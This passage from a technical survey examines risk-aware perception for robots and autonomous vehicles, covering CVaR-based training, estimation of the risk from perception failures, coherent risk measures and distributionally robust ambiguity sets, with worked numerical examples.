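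| Training method | Risk term in the loss | Data chosen by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no risk function | 234 ± 62 | 152 ± 89 |
| α = 0 | 492 ± 6 | 334 ± 102 |
| α = 0.2 | 473 ± 18 | 500 ± 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 486 ± 12 | 404 ± 86 |
| α = 0.8 | 489 ± 8 | 438 ± 59 |
| α = 0.99 | 391 ± 59 | 273 ± 65 |

The paper's main results are the improvements from 234 to 492 steps with the risk term and from 152 to 500, the maximum, with risk-chosen data. Each is the best of five settings, and the two use different values of α. The improvements are about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even after picking the best setting.

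The differences between values of α are much less certain. With the risk term, every α from 0 to 0.8 gave nearly the same result, though the ordinary average did best. With data chosen by risk, α = 0.2 beat α = 0 by 166 steps, but the standard error of that difference is about 100.

Performance fell at α = 0.99 in both columns. Corso and colleagues think this setting is probably too pessimistic. If the calculation always assumes the worst future errors, the pendulum may be unable to avoid failure from any state, so the network gains nothing by being accurate.

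A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a car crashes with probability 0.1 after a miss and 0.01 after a detection, and a crash again has a cost of 1. At α = 0 the two risks differ by 0.09. At α = 0.9 they are 1 and 0.1, a difference of 0.9, so moderate caution strengthens the training signal. At α = 0.99 both risks are 1 and the signal disappears. This explanation is plausible, but with five training runs, the fall from the result at α = 0.8 is smaller than two standard errors in each column.

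### The aircraft test

For the aircraft, Corso and colleagues considered only missed detections, because false alarms in their model cause unnecessary manoeuvres but not collisions. They trained detectors in four ways, with three runs each: with no risk function, with the risk term, with risk-chosen data, and with both. They then simulated 1,000 nearly head-on encounters in which both aircraft flew straight and, without an avoidance manoeuvre, would have had a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally.

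The risk term alone reduced near collisions slightly. Choosing training images by risk alone reduced them by 33 per cent, and combining the two reduced them by 37 per cent, so most of the gain came from the choice of images. Precision and recall barely changed, so the gain did not come from the detector simply reporting aircraft more readily, which would have caused more false alarms.

The 37 per cent reduction does not depend on the error model being right. The simulator generated images and ran the actual detector on them, so if the detector had missed the same aircraft for several seconds, the result would have reflected those misses. The error model only guided the training, which requires knowing only which errors are more dangerous than others. If every risk value were ten times too low, the data weights would keep the same proportions and the designer could correct the loss by raising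 λ. But a designer who read those values as real collision risks would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

All the training and test images came from one flight simulator and showed the airspace around one airport, Palo Alto. The reduction might be smaller for a real camera or a different background.

### Does a cautious alpha make up for a wrong error model?

Corso and colleagues say they use CVaR because the error model may be wrong, and they propose a more conservative risk function when designers have less confidence in that model. Their experiments vary α but not the mismatch between assumed and actual errors. A direct test would distort the error model by known amounts and check whether the best α rises with the distortion. The experiments surely included some mismatch, because trained networks do not make exactly Gaussian errors. But with the risk term, α = 0 did as well as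 any cautious setting, so the pendulum results give little support to the idea that caution compensates for a wrong model.

In principle, CVaR can compensate for a wrong error model. In the earlier example, the detector's misses come in runs because of glare in 2 per cent of scenes. After one miss, the true probability of two more is about 0.15, since the first miss is evidence of glare, but a model that assumes independent misses gives 0.01. Setting α = 0.9 raises the computed risk to 0.1, which is still too low, and α = 0.95 raises it to 0.2, which is enough. The right α depends on the size of the model's error, which the designer does not know, although a general theory describes which model errors CVaR covers.

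No value of α helps with an error that the model leaves out. For the pendulum's angle, Corso and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with 11 possible errors between −0.4 and 0.4 radians, which they describe as two standard deviations either way. Nearly 5 per cent of Gaussian errors fall outside that range. Even the worst sequence considered at α = 1 contains no angle error larger than 0.4 radians, so in the model a pendulum leaning 0.5 radians can never appear upright. If a real network misread the angle by −0.6 radians, the pendulum would appear to lean the other way, and the motor might push it over. The risk table has no entry for an error this large, so when one occurs in training, the network that imitates the table has to extrapolate.

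The grid may also make small errors too common. Corso and colleagues placed more of the 11 points near zero and weighted each point in proportion to its Gaussian density. As described, these weights do not correct for the uneven spacing, so the crowded points near zero together receive too much probability. For example, if the points halved in size from 0.4 radians towards zero, the standard deviation would fall from 0.2 to about 0.12 radians. The paper does not list the points, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger.

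Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no safety guarantee, so a perception system designed with it still needs separate testing and validation. They also acknowledge that it assumes the distribution of each perception error depends only on the current state. Many real systems filter successive images into a smoothed track, which carries old errors forward. A designer could add the filter's contents to the state, but the table would grow quickly.

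### Scoring a failure on the road

A risk function can also help a machine decide how to respond to an error it has already made. Perception failures are too frequent for a car to brake at every one, so *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating how much a detected failure adds to the danger of the car's current plan.

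Suppose the radar finds an obstacle that the camera misses, and the car's software trusts the camera. A separate monitor notices the conflict and infers that the radar is right. The method then builds plausible versions of the scene that include the obstacle. A prediction network simulates how the other road users might move if the car keeps to its plan, both in the scene the car perceived and in the plausible ones. This yields two distributions of a danger score, such as one based on the time to collision. Call a score from the perceived scene A and one from the plausible scenes B. The relative scenario risk is

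P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

where the threshold θ is a high percentile of A, such as the 99th. It is the probability that the plausible scene is dangerous given that the perceived scene is not. The threshold adapts to the situation. If a correctly detected car cuts in while the system misjudges the speed of a distant cyclist, the situation is dangerous but the failure adds almost nothing to it, so there is no alarm.

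A and B are related because most of the scene is the same in both, but the method can only sample them separately. Antonante and colleagues handle this with copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one. They do not know the true copula, but limits that hold for all copulas give a lower bound on the relative risk. Let p be the chosen percentile as a fraction, and v the share of plausible futures with a score no higher than θ. When v is at most p, the bound is 1 − v/p. With p = 0.99 and v = 0.05, the bound is about 0.95. The method raises an alarm when the bound, after an allowance for sampling error, exceeds 0.9.

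Antonante and colleagues tested it on 100 hand-designed scenarios in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. The failures included missed objects, phantom objects, wrong speeds and errors in the car's own position. The best version caught 22 of the 24 scenarios that ended in a collision and raised five false alarms in the other 76. It gave 4.72 seconds' warning on average, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86. A simpler method based on collision probability scored 0.43. A worst-case method, which assumes that other road users may steer towards a collision, scored 0.39. It caught 23 of the 24 collisions but raised an alarm in about 94 of the 100 scenarios.

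The best version used the 99th percentile and 1,000 samples from each distribution. By the paper's formula, the allowance for sampling error is then about 0.039, which is too large to put an upper limit on a 99th percentile. The guaranteed lower bound falls to zero, and avoiding this would take about 15,000 samples. The good scores are therefore experimental results that the formal guarantee does not cover.

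Unlike the risk function of Corso and colleagues, this method does not require the rate of perception failures, because it is applied only after a failure. It does require a monitor that detects the failure and a set of plausible scenes that includes the true one. The test supplied both, and Antonante and colleagues generated the plausible scenes by adding small Gaussian errors to the true scene, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m in position. The scores therefore measure how well the method estimates danger when given roughly correct information about what went wrong, and a car on the road would often have worse information.

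### Later methods

Speed was another obstacle to using the method in a moving car, because each assessment took 0.29 seconds on average. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a neural network, SPARQ, to make a similar judgement 42 times a second. They took recorded nuPlan scenes, hid a road user from the planner, and scored the resulting plan with the road user put back. SPARQ learned to predict these scores and to suggest a safer plan when the score was bad. On new data, its false-positive rate was 8.1 per cent and its false-negative rate was 8.5 per cent. SPARQ still needs a monitor to report the failure and give the missed object's approximate position and speed.

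*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) predicts collisions from the internal signals of UniAD, a neural network that plans a path directly from camera images. The predictor, RiskMonitor, learns from examples of plans that would collide with simulated road users, and its alarms can trigger braking. The closed-loop test covers 2,439 runs but just 14 scenes, so only large differences between methods are statistically significant.

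*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of training perception for its consequences. It turns formal safety rules into scores for the whole system and fine-tunes a perception model by trial and error to improve those scores. In simulation, systems with the fine-tuned models were safer than systems with ordinary perception models.

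Cong and Luong provide separate evidence that accuracy is a poor substitute for such scores. They compared how a sharper image affected perception, using several measures, with how it affected the braking decision. Among nuScenes frames where both changed, one improved while the other got worse 25 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the perception measure. They also trained a simple model to choose which frames should get the sharper image. It chose better when trained on the effect on braking than on published measures of perception quality, though they devised this comparison after seeing earlier results.

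*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) replaces the error distribution with a contract, which specifies which estimates perception may produce in each true state. When an estimate arrives, the method finds all the safe states that could have produced it and gives the controller the riskiest one. For a car keeping to its lane, that is the state farthest from the lane's centre. The paper proves that the car stays within its safe set as long as every estimate obeys the contract. The designer doesn't have to specify how likely each error is, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors larger than the contract allows.

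## Conservative risk measures and the model errors they cover

Suppose the designer of the stopping car guards against bad luck by averaging over the worst tenth of approaches instead of all of them. Every collision falls in that tenth, so the average rises from 0.00135 to 0.0135. A second designer averages over all approaches but suspects that overestimates above 1.5 m are ten times as common as the error model implies. Her average is also 0.0135. An average over the worst outcomes always equals an ordinary average under some worse error model, so a designer can work out which wrong models a given level of caution covers.

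### Four risk measures

Let X be the cost. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that X stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR_α(X) = min{x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α}.

VaR marks where the worst 1 − α share of outcomes begins and ignores how bad they get after that. CVaR averages over that share. Corso and colleagues define it as the average of all costs at or above the VaR, which works for costs that vary continuously but not for a cost of 0 or 1. At α = 0.9 the stopping car's VaR is 0, so their formula would average over every approach and return 0.00135. A formula in *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) handles both cases:

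CVaR_α(X) = min over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

Setting t to the VaR always gives the minimum. For the car, t = 0 gives the correct value, 0.00135/0.1 = 0.0135.

The entropic risk measure uses an exponential to give high costs extra weight:

Ent_θ(X) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θX)].

The parameter θ > 0 sets the caution. Near zero the measure is close to the ordinary average, and for very large θ it approaches the worst outcome. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) chooses θ itself, so the designer sets only α:

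EVaR_α(X) = min over θ > 0 of (1/θ) log( E[exp(θX)] / (1 − α) ).

With a cost of 1 for a collision, the CVaR of the stopping car is the smaller of 1 and 0.00135/(1 − α). The table compares it with the other two measures that use α.

| α | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0017 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.17 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.53 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a single yes-or-no event, VaR jumps from 0 to 1 when 1 − α falls below 0.00135, so it carries the same information as a chance constraint. The same α gives very different amounts of caution in CVaR and EVaR, so a designer can't reuse a value chosen for one in the other.

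### Which wrong models CVaR covers

Let P be the error model and Q any other distribution whose density is nowhere more than 1/(1 − α) times that of P. To make the average cost under Q as high as possible, give the costliest outcomes the maximum density and the rest none. Q's total probability of 1 runs out once those outcomes make up a 1 − α share of P. The highest possible average is therefore the average over the worst 1 − α share under P, which is the CVaR:

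CVaR_α(X) = max{ E_Q[X] : Q ≤ P/(1 − α) everywhere }.

Mathematicians call this the dual form. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a training method on it and describes the link between CVaR and robustness to modelling errors as well established.

If the car's true error spread is 0.75 m instead of the modelled 0.5 m, the true collision probability is 0.0228, about 17 times the modelled probability. CVaR covers this mistake if 1/(1 − α) is at least 17, so α must be at least about 0.94.

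The wider Gaussian is not in the set that defines CVaR for any α below 1, including 0.94. Its density is more than 17 times the nominal density for errors beyond about 1.7 m, and the ratio grows without limit as the error increases. CVaR still covers the mistake because the cost is the same for all overestimates above 1.5 m, so only their total probability matters.

A cost that rises with severity requires a higher α to cover the same model error. Suppose the true errors follow the heavy-tailed t distribution with the same mean and spread as the model. With a cost of 1 for any collision, α = 0.80 is enough. If an overestimate above 2.5 m causes a crash with a cost of 100, the true expected cost is about 120 times the modelled one, and α must reach 0.992. The error model is equally wrong in both cases, so a designer needs the cost function as well as the error data to choose α.

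### Limits on relative entropy

The two entropic measures have dual forms of their own, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out for rewards instead of costs. They measure the distance between models by relative entropy, KL(Q, P), which is the average under Q of log(Q/P). With the signs reversed for costs, the forms are

Ent_θ(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − KL(Q, P)/θ },

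EVaR_α(X) = max{ E_Q[X] : KL(Q, P) ≤ −log(1 − α) }.

If Q never exceeds P/(1 − α), then log(Q/P) never exceeds −log(1 − α), and neither does its average. The EVaR set therefore contains every distribution in the CVaR set, so EVaR is at least as large as CVaR at the same α.

EVaR's set also contains distributions that CVaR's set excludes. The relative entropy from the nominal distribution is 0.22 for the Gaussian with a spread of 0.75 m and 0.19 for the t distribution. Both are within the limit at α = 0.2, so EVaR at that level is at least the true expected cost under either distribution, whatever the cost function. The larger set also makes the bound looser. For the car, EVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.073, more than three times the probability of 0.0228 under the wider Gaussian.

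The entropic risk measure penalizes each distribution Q by its distance from the model P instead of limiting Q to a set. If the true distribution is Q, the expected value of X is at most Ent_θ(X) + KL(Q, P)/θ. This guarantee weakens gradually as the model gets worse, whereas a CVaR or EVaR guarantee no longer holds once Q is outside the set.

### Errors with no probability in the model

If an event has zero probability under P, it also has zero probability under every Q in the CVaR set, because Q can multiply probabilities by at most 1/(1 − α). The same is true with relative entropy, which is infinite for any Q that gives the event positive probability. So if only an error outside the model can cause collisions, the computed risk is zero for every α below 1. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the worst outcome that has positive probability under the model.

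The jaywalking pedestrian in Tempe was such an omission, and no choice of α would have revealed it.

Very thin tails cause nearly the same problem. If the car stops 2.5 m short of the object instead of 1.5 m, the collision probability is 0.00000029 under the Gaussian model and 0.0016 under the t distribution. CVaR computed from the Gaussian model reaches 0.0016 only when α is about 0.9998. A designer who chose α = 0.94 for the 1.5 m margin and kept it for the 2.5 m margin would get 0.000005, about 1/300 of the true probability.

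The designer can repair the error model by giving the missing event a small probability, say one in 10,000. CVaR at α = 0.99 then treats the event as if it happened up to once in 100 approaches. But the designer has to think of the event first, because these measures only reweight errors that are already in the model.

### Coherence, and axioms for robots

A coherent risk measure has four properties:

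- Monotonicity: if one cost is at least as high as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

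CVaR and EVaR satisfy all four coherence axioms, but VaR lacks subadditivity. At α = 0.998, one stopping car has a VaR of 0 because it avoids a collision with probability 0.99865. Two independent cars have a combined VaR of 1 because the probability that neither collides is only 0.9973. An operator using VaR could therefore report zero risk for a fleet by assessing each car separately.

The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so its result depends on the units of cost. With θ = 1 and a cost of 1 for a crash, the car's risk is 0.0023, about 0.2 per cent of the cost of the crash. If the designer counts the same crash as 100 smaller units without changing θ, the risk is 93 per cent of that cost. Dividing θ by 100 restores the original percentage, so a value of θ can be interpreted only if the units of cost are known.

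By a general theorem, every coherent risk measure equals the largest expected cost over some fixed set of distributions, and every such set defines a coherent measure. Choosing a coherent measure therefore means choosing a set of wrong models to guard against.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should use measures with these four properties and two more. They treat risk as the deposit an agency would require from a robot's owner, before letting the robot operate, to cover the costs it might cause. Under their fifth axiom, comonotone additivity, two costs that always rise and fall together need the sum of their separate deposits, since neither can offset the other. Under the sixth, law invariance, two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of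 CVaRs at different levels.

They argue for the axioms largely by showing what goes wrong without them. One popular measure adds the variance of the cost to its mean. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and a second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first never costs more than the second, but its score is higher, at 3.75 against 3.44, because its low cost of 1 raises the variance. A robot that minimised this score would choose the worse controller. VaR can fail more dangerously. In another of their examples, a robot that uses VaR accepts a 20 per cent chance of a cost of ten billion to reduce a more ordinary cost from 2 to 1.99.

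Majumdar and Pavone raise some of the objections themselves. Subadditivity rewards diversification, which makes sense for a fleet of robots or a set of separate tasks. Its meaning is less clear for a humanoid robot whose cost adds torso tilt to gaze error, since the robot cannot separate the two. The axioms also allow many measures, from the plain average to the worst case, and Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in each application.

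Law invariance makes the deposit depend only on the assumed distribution of costs, which is harder to defend when the error model may be wrong. A designer who measured the error spread over twenty approaches needs the same deposit as one who measured the same spread over twenty thousand. The first designer could use a higher α, but the axioms give no reason to.

### Caution over many steps

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the dual form to sequences of decisions. An adversary may multiply the probability of each transition between states by some factor, as long as the new probabilities still add up to one and the product of the factors along any path is at most 1/(1 − α). The highest expected total cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost. The proof treats the product of the factors as a weight on the whole path and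 applies the dual form to paths instead of single errors.

At α = 0.9, the adversary has a budget of ten, so it can make one transition ten times as likely, or two transitions each about three times as likely, but not every transition ten times as likely. In the closed loop, the transition probabilities include the probabilities of perception errors, so the budget limits how wrong the error model may be over a whole encounter.

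Chow and colleagues write each factor as a function of the last two states. Grand-Clément's version lets each factor depend on the whole history, which the equality requires in general. The adversary can therefore make a perception system more likely to miss after earlier misses, as happens with glare.

A designer can also apply CVaR at every step, to the cost of that step plus the CVaR already computed for the next one. The adversary can then multiply probabilities by up to 1/(1 − α) at each step, so over n steps it can multiply a path's probability by up to (1/(1 − α))ⁿ.

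The detector that independently misses an object in 10 per cent of frames shows how quickly the caution compounds. A crash has a cost of 1 and requires a miss in all of the last three useful frames in one case, and all of the last six in another.

| α | Once, 3 frames | Every step, 3 frames | Once, 6 frames | Every step, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000002 | 0.00006 |
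| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.000005 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00001 | 1 |

At α = 0.9, the stepwise measure treats a crash as certain, however many frames there are, because the worst tenth of outcomes at every step are all misses. Chow and colleagues call stepwise risk very conservative for this reason. The pendulum's poor results at α = 0.99 are similar, although Corso and colleagues applied CVaR to the whole future cost rather than to each step.

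When glare makes misses come in runs, the true crash probability is 0.015 for three frames and 0.0106 for six. To cover these probabilities, CVaR applied once needs α = 0.93 for three frames and 0.9999 for six, while the stepwise version needs only about 0.60 and 0.79. A fixed limit on the total correction becomes too small when an error persists, because a miss in each further frame of glare is about nine times as likely as the model assumes.

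The stepwise measure can be less cautious than CVaR applied once to the final cost. Suppose a machine will soon learn whether the air is clear or foggy, which are equally likely. In clear air the final cost is 9, 9 or 11 with equal probability, and in fog it is 0, 0 or 20. At α = 1/3, CVaR averages the worst two of the three costs, which gives 10 in either case, so the stepwise risk today is also 10. Applied once to all six outcomes, CVaR averages the worst four and gives 12.25. If the limit is 10, a designer who applies CVaR once rejects the plan today, even though its CVaR will meet the limit in either weather once the machine learns which it is.

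Majumdar and Pavone consider such reversals irrational and recommend the stepwise version, which avoids them. They concede that its result is hard to interpret, since the CVaR of a total is an average over bad journeys but a CVaR of CVaRs has no such plain meaning. Grand-Clément points out that stepwise measures also generally break law invariance, because the result can depend on when the machine incurs its costs as well as on their total. Under fairly general assumptions, the only coherent measures that are law invariant and avoid reversals are the plain average and the worst case. The entropic measure also meets both conditions, but it isn't coherent. A robot therefore cannot satisfy Majumdar and Pavone's sixth axiom over the whole journey and also follow their advice for sequential decisions, unless it ignores risk or plans only for the worst case.

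Applying CVaR once also makes planning harder. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), on route planning for planetary rovers, notes that the best action generally depends on both the current state and the costs so far. Chow and colleagues handle this by adding the remaining tail share to the state and updating it after each step. Their program took about two hours on a map of 3,312 cells. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) finds that the true CVaR of the policy this method returns can differ from the computed value. This flaw does not affect the result about the adversary's budget, because that result concerns a fixed policy.

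### Tests with wrong models

Chow and colleagues also tested their planner on a map that was wrong. A simulated vehicle had to cross a grid with 80 obstacles, and one move in twenty went in a random direction. They planned routes on the original map, then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5, much as a faulty measurement of the terrain would. In 400 runs, the planner that minimised average cost failed more than 120 times. The CVaR planner, with a tail share of 0.11 (α = 0.89), failed five times, and its successful routes cost only about 4 per cent more.

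The theorem does not explain this large improvement. On the original map, the chance of hitting an obstacle in an empty cell was zero, so the shifted maps lie outside the set of wrong models that CVaR covers. The cautious planner probably hit fewer obstacles because it kept its distance from them to allow for movement errors, and that distance also happened to protect it from map errors. A rule to stay one cell further away might have worked as well, but the paper did not test one.

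More recent experiments use reinforcement learning. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in simulation. Their baseline policy maximised average reward, and five other policies also had to keep the CVaR of the reward above a floor. They then tested all six in eight conditions absent from training, two of which involved wrong observations. In one, a slowly drifting error corrupted the robot's measured velocity, whereas the training noise had stayed within a fixed range. In the other, the robot received old observations instead of current ones 60 per cent of the time.

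With the drifting error, the most cautious policy (α = 0.95) earned nearly twice the baseline's reward, both on average and in the worst cases. With old observations, a moderate policy (α = 0.75) did best. The baseline did best when the experimenters changed the strength of the joint control or tilted the ground by 20 degrees. Caution therefore helped with both kinds of wrong observation. The experiments tested each disturbance at only one strength, so they do not show whether a larger observation error calls for a higher α.

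On a real robot, the share of successful trials varied in a similar way.

| Policy | Flat ground | Ramp | Artificial grass with hidden cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| α = 0.75 | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| α = 0.95 | 100% | 55% | 85% |

The most cautious policy took short steps and sometimes could not climb the ramp. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials for each entry, although the percentages fit 20 trials better. With so few trials, only the largest differences are likely to be real.

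Other tests support the same conclusion but are less informative about perception. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed the transition probabilities after training and found lower costs with CVaR than with the mean as its outer risk measure. In *DiffCVaR* (2026), which combines learning with a CVaR safety constraint, an optimisation-based controller with such a constraint was often more robust in unfamiliar conditions than a purely learned policy. With the risk measure and level of risk fixed, letting the safety margin adapt to the situation cut collisions from 14.4 to 7.6 per cent.

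*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise to the observations of policies trained without noise and found consistently high losses. It warns that robustness to one tested change does not ensure robustness to another, even when both affect the same part of the system. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) takes a finished policy and searches for the largest deviation in the observation model that keeps performance above a chosen threshold. Instead of picking an α, the designer judges whether the real sensor could be that far off, which may be easier than judging whether 0.9 or 0.95 is cautious enough.

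## Distributionally robust optimisation and the choice of ambiguity set

When a designer picks a value of α for CVaR, that choice also determines a set of alternative error models to guard against, which the designer may never examine. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the designer chooses the set of error distributions directly, then picks the decision with the best worst-case result over that set. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing this set, called the ambiguity set, because one that is too small leaves out the true error distribution and one that is too large can require a margin that no car could use.

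### The min-max problem

Let x be the decision, ε the perception error, C(x, ε) the resulting cost and 𝒜 the ambiguity set. DRO solves

min over x of max over Q in 𝒜 of E_Q[C(x, ε)].

The inner maximum works like an adversary who sees the decision and then picks the most damaging distribution in 𝒜. If 𝒜 contains only the error model P, the problem is ordinary risk minimisation. If 𝒜 contains every distribution, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst error.

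For the stopping car, x is the margin m. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the collision probability Q(ε > m) to stay below a limit β for every Q in 𝒜, and the designer looks for the smallest margin that satisfies the constraint.

To compare different kinds of ambiguity set, suppose the true error distribution is the wider Gaussian from earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.75 m instead of 0.5 m. Its collision probability at the 1.5 m margin is 0.023. Each set below is just large enough to contain this distribution, so if the worst-case collision probability over a set is above 0.023, the excess comes from the other distributions in the set.

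### Known mean and variance

A designer may trust the mean of zero and the standard deviation σ = 0.5 m but not the Gaussian shape. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest probability that any of them can assign to an overestimate of m or more:

σ² / (σ² + m²).

For the 1.5 m margin the bound is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, about 74 times the Gaussian figure. One distribution reaches the bound exactly, with an overestimate of 1.5 m in a tenth of approaches and an underestimate of 0.17 m in the rest.

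With a limit of 0.001, the margin has to be 0.5 × √(1/0.001 − 1) = 15.8 m. The adversary now chooses a sensor that errs by less than 2 cm in 999 approaches out of 1,000 and overestimates the distance by 15.8 m in the other one. A detector that usually finds the stopped car but occasionally reports the lorry beyond it would behave in much the same way.

If the designer also knows that the error distribution has a single peak, the bound falls to 4/9 of Cantelli's for any margin above about 1.3 standard deviations. The margin is then 0.5 × √(4/0.009 − 1) = 10.5 m, which is still too large to be useful on a road.

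This set contains all the heavy-tailed distributions with the right mean and standard deviation, including the t distribution, but not the wider Gaussian, whose standard deviation is wrong. If the set allows standard deviations up to 0.75 m, the worst collision probability at 1.5 m rises to 0.5625/2.8125 = 0.2.

More data hardly reduces the conservatism of such sets, which Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) call irreducible in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*. The 15.8 m margin for the stopping car, for example, already assumes perfect knowledge of the mean and variance.

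### Relative-entropy balls

A relative-entropy ball, the kind of set EVaR uses, contains every Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ r. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018), Calafiore in 2007 used such sets to choose investment portfolios, and Jiang and Guan in 2016 studied chance constraints with a broader class of sets.

For the two Gaussians, the relative entropy is

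log(0.5/0.75) + 0.75²/(2 × 0.5²) − 1/2 = −0.405 + 1.125 − 0.5 = 0.22.

To raise the collision probability as far as this radius allows, the adversary multiplies the density of all colliding errors by one factor and that of all other errors by another. Varying the factor within either group would use up relative entropy without causing more collisions. The worst probability q therefore depends only on the nominal probability p = 0.00135, through

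q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 0.22.

The solution is q = 0.072, where the two terms are 0.288 and −0.068. EVaR at α = 0.2 gave almost the same result, because its ball has almost the same radius.

As with EVaR, no distribution in the ball includes errors that the model leaves out. This matters most when the designer uses the recorded errors as the model, with equal probability on each. If none of 1,000 recorded overestimates exceeds 1.5 m, the worst collision probability in the ball is zero at any radius. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering*, Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025) also point out that relative entropy cannot compare a discrete distribution with a continuous one. A ball around the recorded errors therefore excludes the continuous distribution that produced them.

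### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Pair each error ε under P with an error ε′ under Q, in whatever way makes the movement cheapest. Then

W_q(P, Q) = ( min E[ |ε − ε′|^q ] )^(1/q),

where the minimum is over all pairings. Wasserstein-1 is the average distance moved, and Wasserstein-2 is the root mean square distance, which gives long moves more weight. Both are in metres here.

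The pairing of the two Gaussians that moves errors the least matches each error x under the narrow one with 1.5x under the wide one, a move of 0.5|x|. If the narrow Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the two radii are the average move, 0.20 m, and the root mean square move, 0.25 m.

A Wasserstein ball allows for errors that nobody has recorded. If the largest of 1,000 recorded overestimates is 1.2 m, the adversary can push that one record past the margin using only 0.3 m × 1/1,000, or 0.3 mm, of the Wasserstein-1 radius. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) describes how the adversary moves the samples closest to failure first, because moving them uses the least of the radius.

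The same strategy gives the worst case around the Gaussian model. The adversary moves every error between some threshold t and 1.5 m up to the edge of the collision zone, and lowers t until it has used up the radius. For Wasserstein-2, t is 0.58 m. The adversary moves a probability of 0.123 by a root mean square distance of 0.71 m, and 0.123 × 0.71² is the squared radius, 0.0625. With the errors that already caused collisions, the total collision probability is 0.125. For Wasserstein-1, t is 0.36 m. The adversary moves a probability of 0.234 by 0.85 m on average, which uses up the radius of 0.20 m and brings the total collision probability to 0.235.

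### Comparing the worst cases

The last column of the table gives the margin that each set requires for a limit of 0.001.

| Ambiguity set | Radius or limit | Worst collision probability at 1.5 m | Margin for a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wider Gaussian alone | – | 0.023 | 2.3 m |
| Relative entropy | 0.22 | 0.072 | 10.6 m |
| Wasserstein-2 | 0.25 m | 0.125 | 9.6 m |
| Mean zero, limited spread | 0.75 m | 0.20 | 23.7 m |
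| Wasserstein-1 | 0.20 m | 0.235 | 201 m |

The 201 m margin is correct, because an adversary allowed to move errors by an average of 0.20 m can leave 999 approaches in 1,000 almost unchanged and move the other one by about 200 m. Wasserstein-2 penalises long moves much more heavily, so its margin is far smaller. A designer who knows that errors cannot exceed some physical limit, such as the sensor's range, can forbid longer moves and reduce the margin to that limit.

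The relative-entropy margin of 10.6 m has a different weakness, which is that it relies heavily on the far tail of the error model, the least trustworthy part. To keep the worst-case probability below 0.001, the nominal probability has to be about 10⁻⁹⁹. A Gaussian reaches that probability at 21 standard deviations, and no data could support a Gaussian tail that far out.

All three balls also contain the t distribution with the same mean and spread as the model. Its relative entropy is 0.19, and it lies about 0.11 m away in Wasserstein-1 and 0.21 m in Wasserstein-2. None of the balls contains the model shifted by a bias of 0.5 m, which has a relative entropy of 0.5 and lies 0.5 m away in both Wasserstein distances. At the 1.5 m margin, that bias produces a collision probability of 0.023, which the worst cases in the table happen to cover, but there is no theoretical guarantee of this for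 other costs.

The designer also has to decide what the distribution describes. A ball around the distribution of single-frame errors contains no information about runs of misses. In the glare example, the true crash probability over three frames was 0.015, whereas independent misses would give 0.001. If the designer builds the ball around the distribution of three-frame sequences, a relative-entropy radius of only 0.03 is enough to include the glare distribution, and the worst crash probability in the ball is 0.016. This is close to the true value because the worst-case distribution, like glare, makes three misses in a row more likely.

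Using a Wasserstein ball for errors that are not lengths requires a further choice. Someone has to decide how far apart "pedestrian" and "vehicle" are, or how many metres a missed object counts as. The main errors in the Tempe crash were of this kind, so the worst case would have depended on these chosen distances, which have no natural unit.

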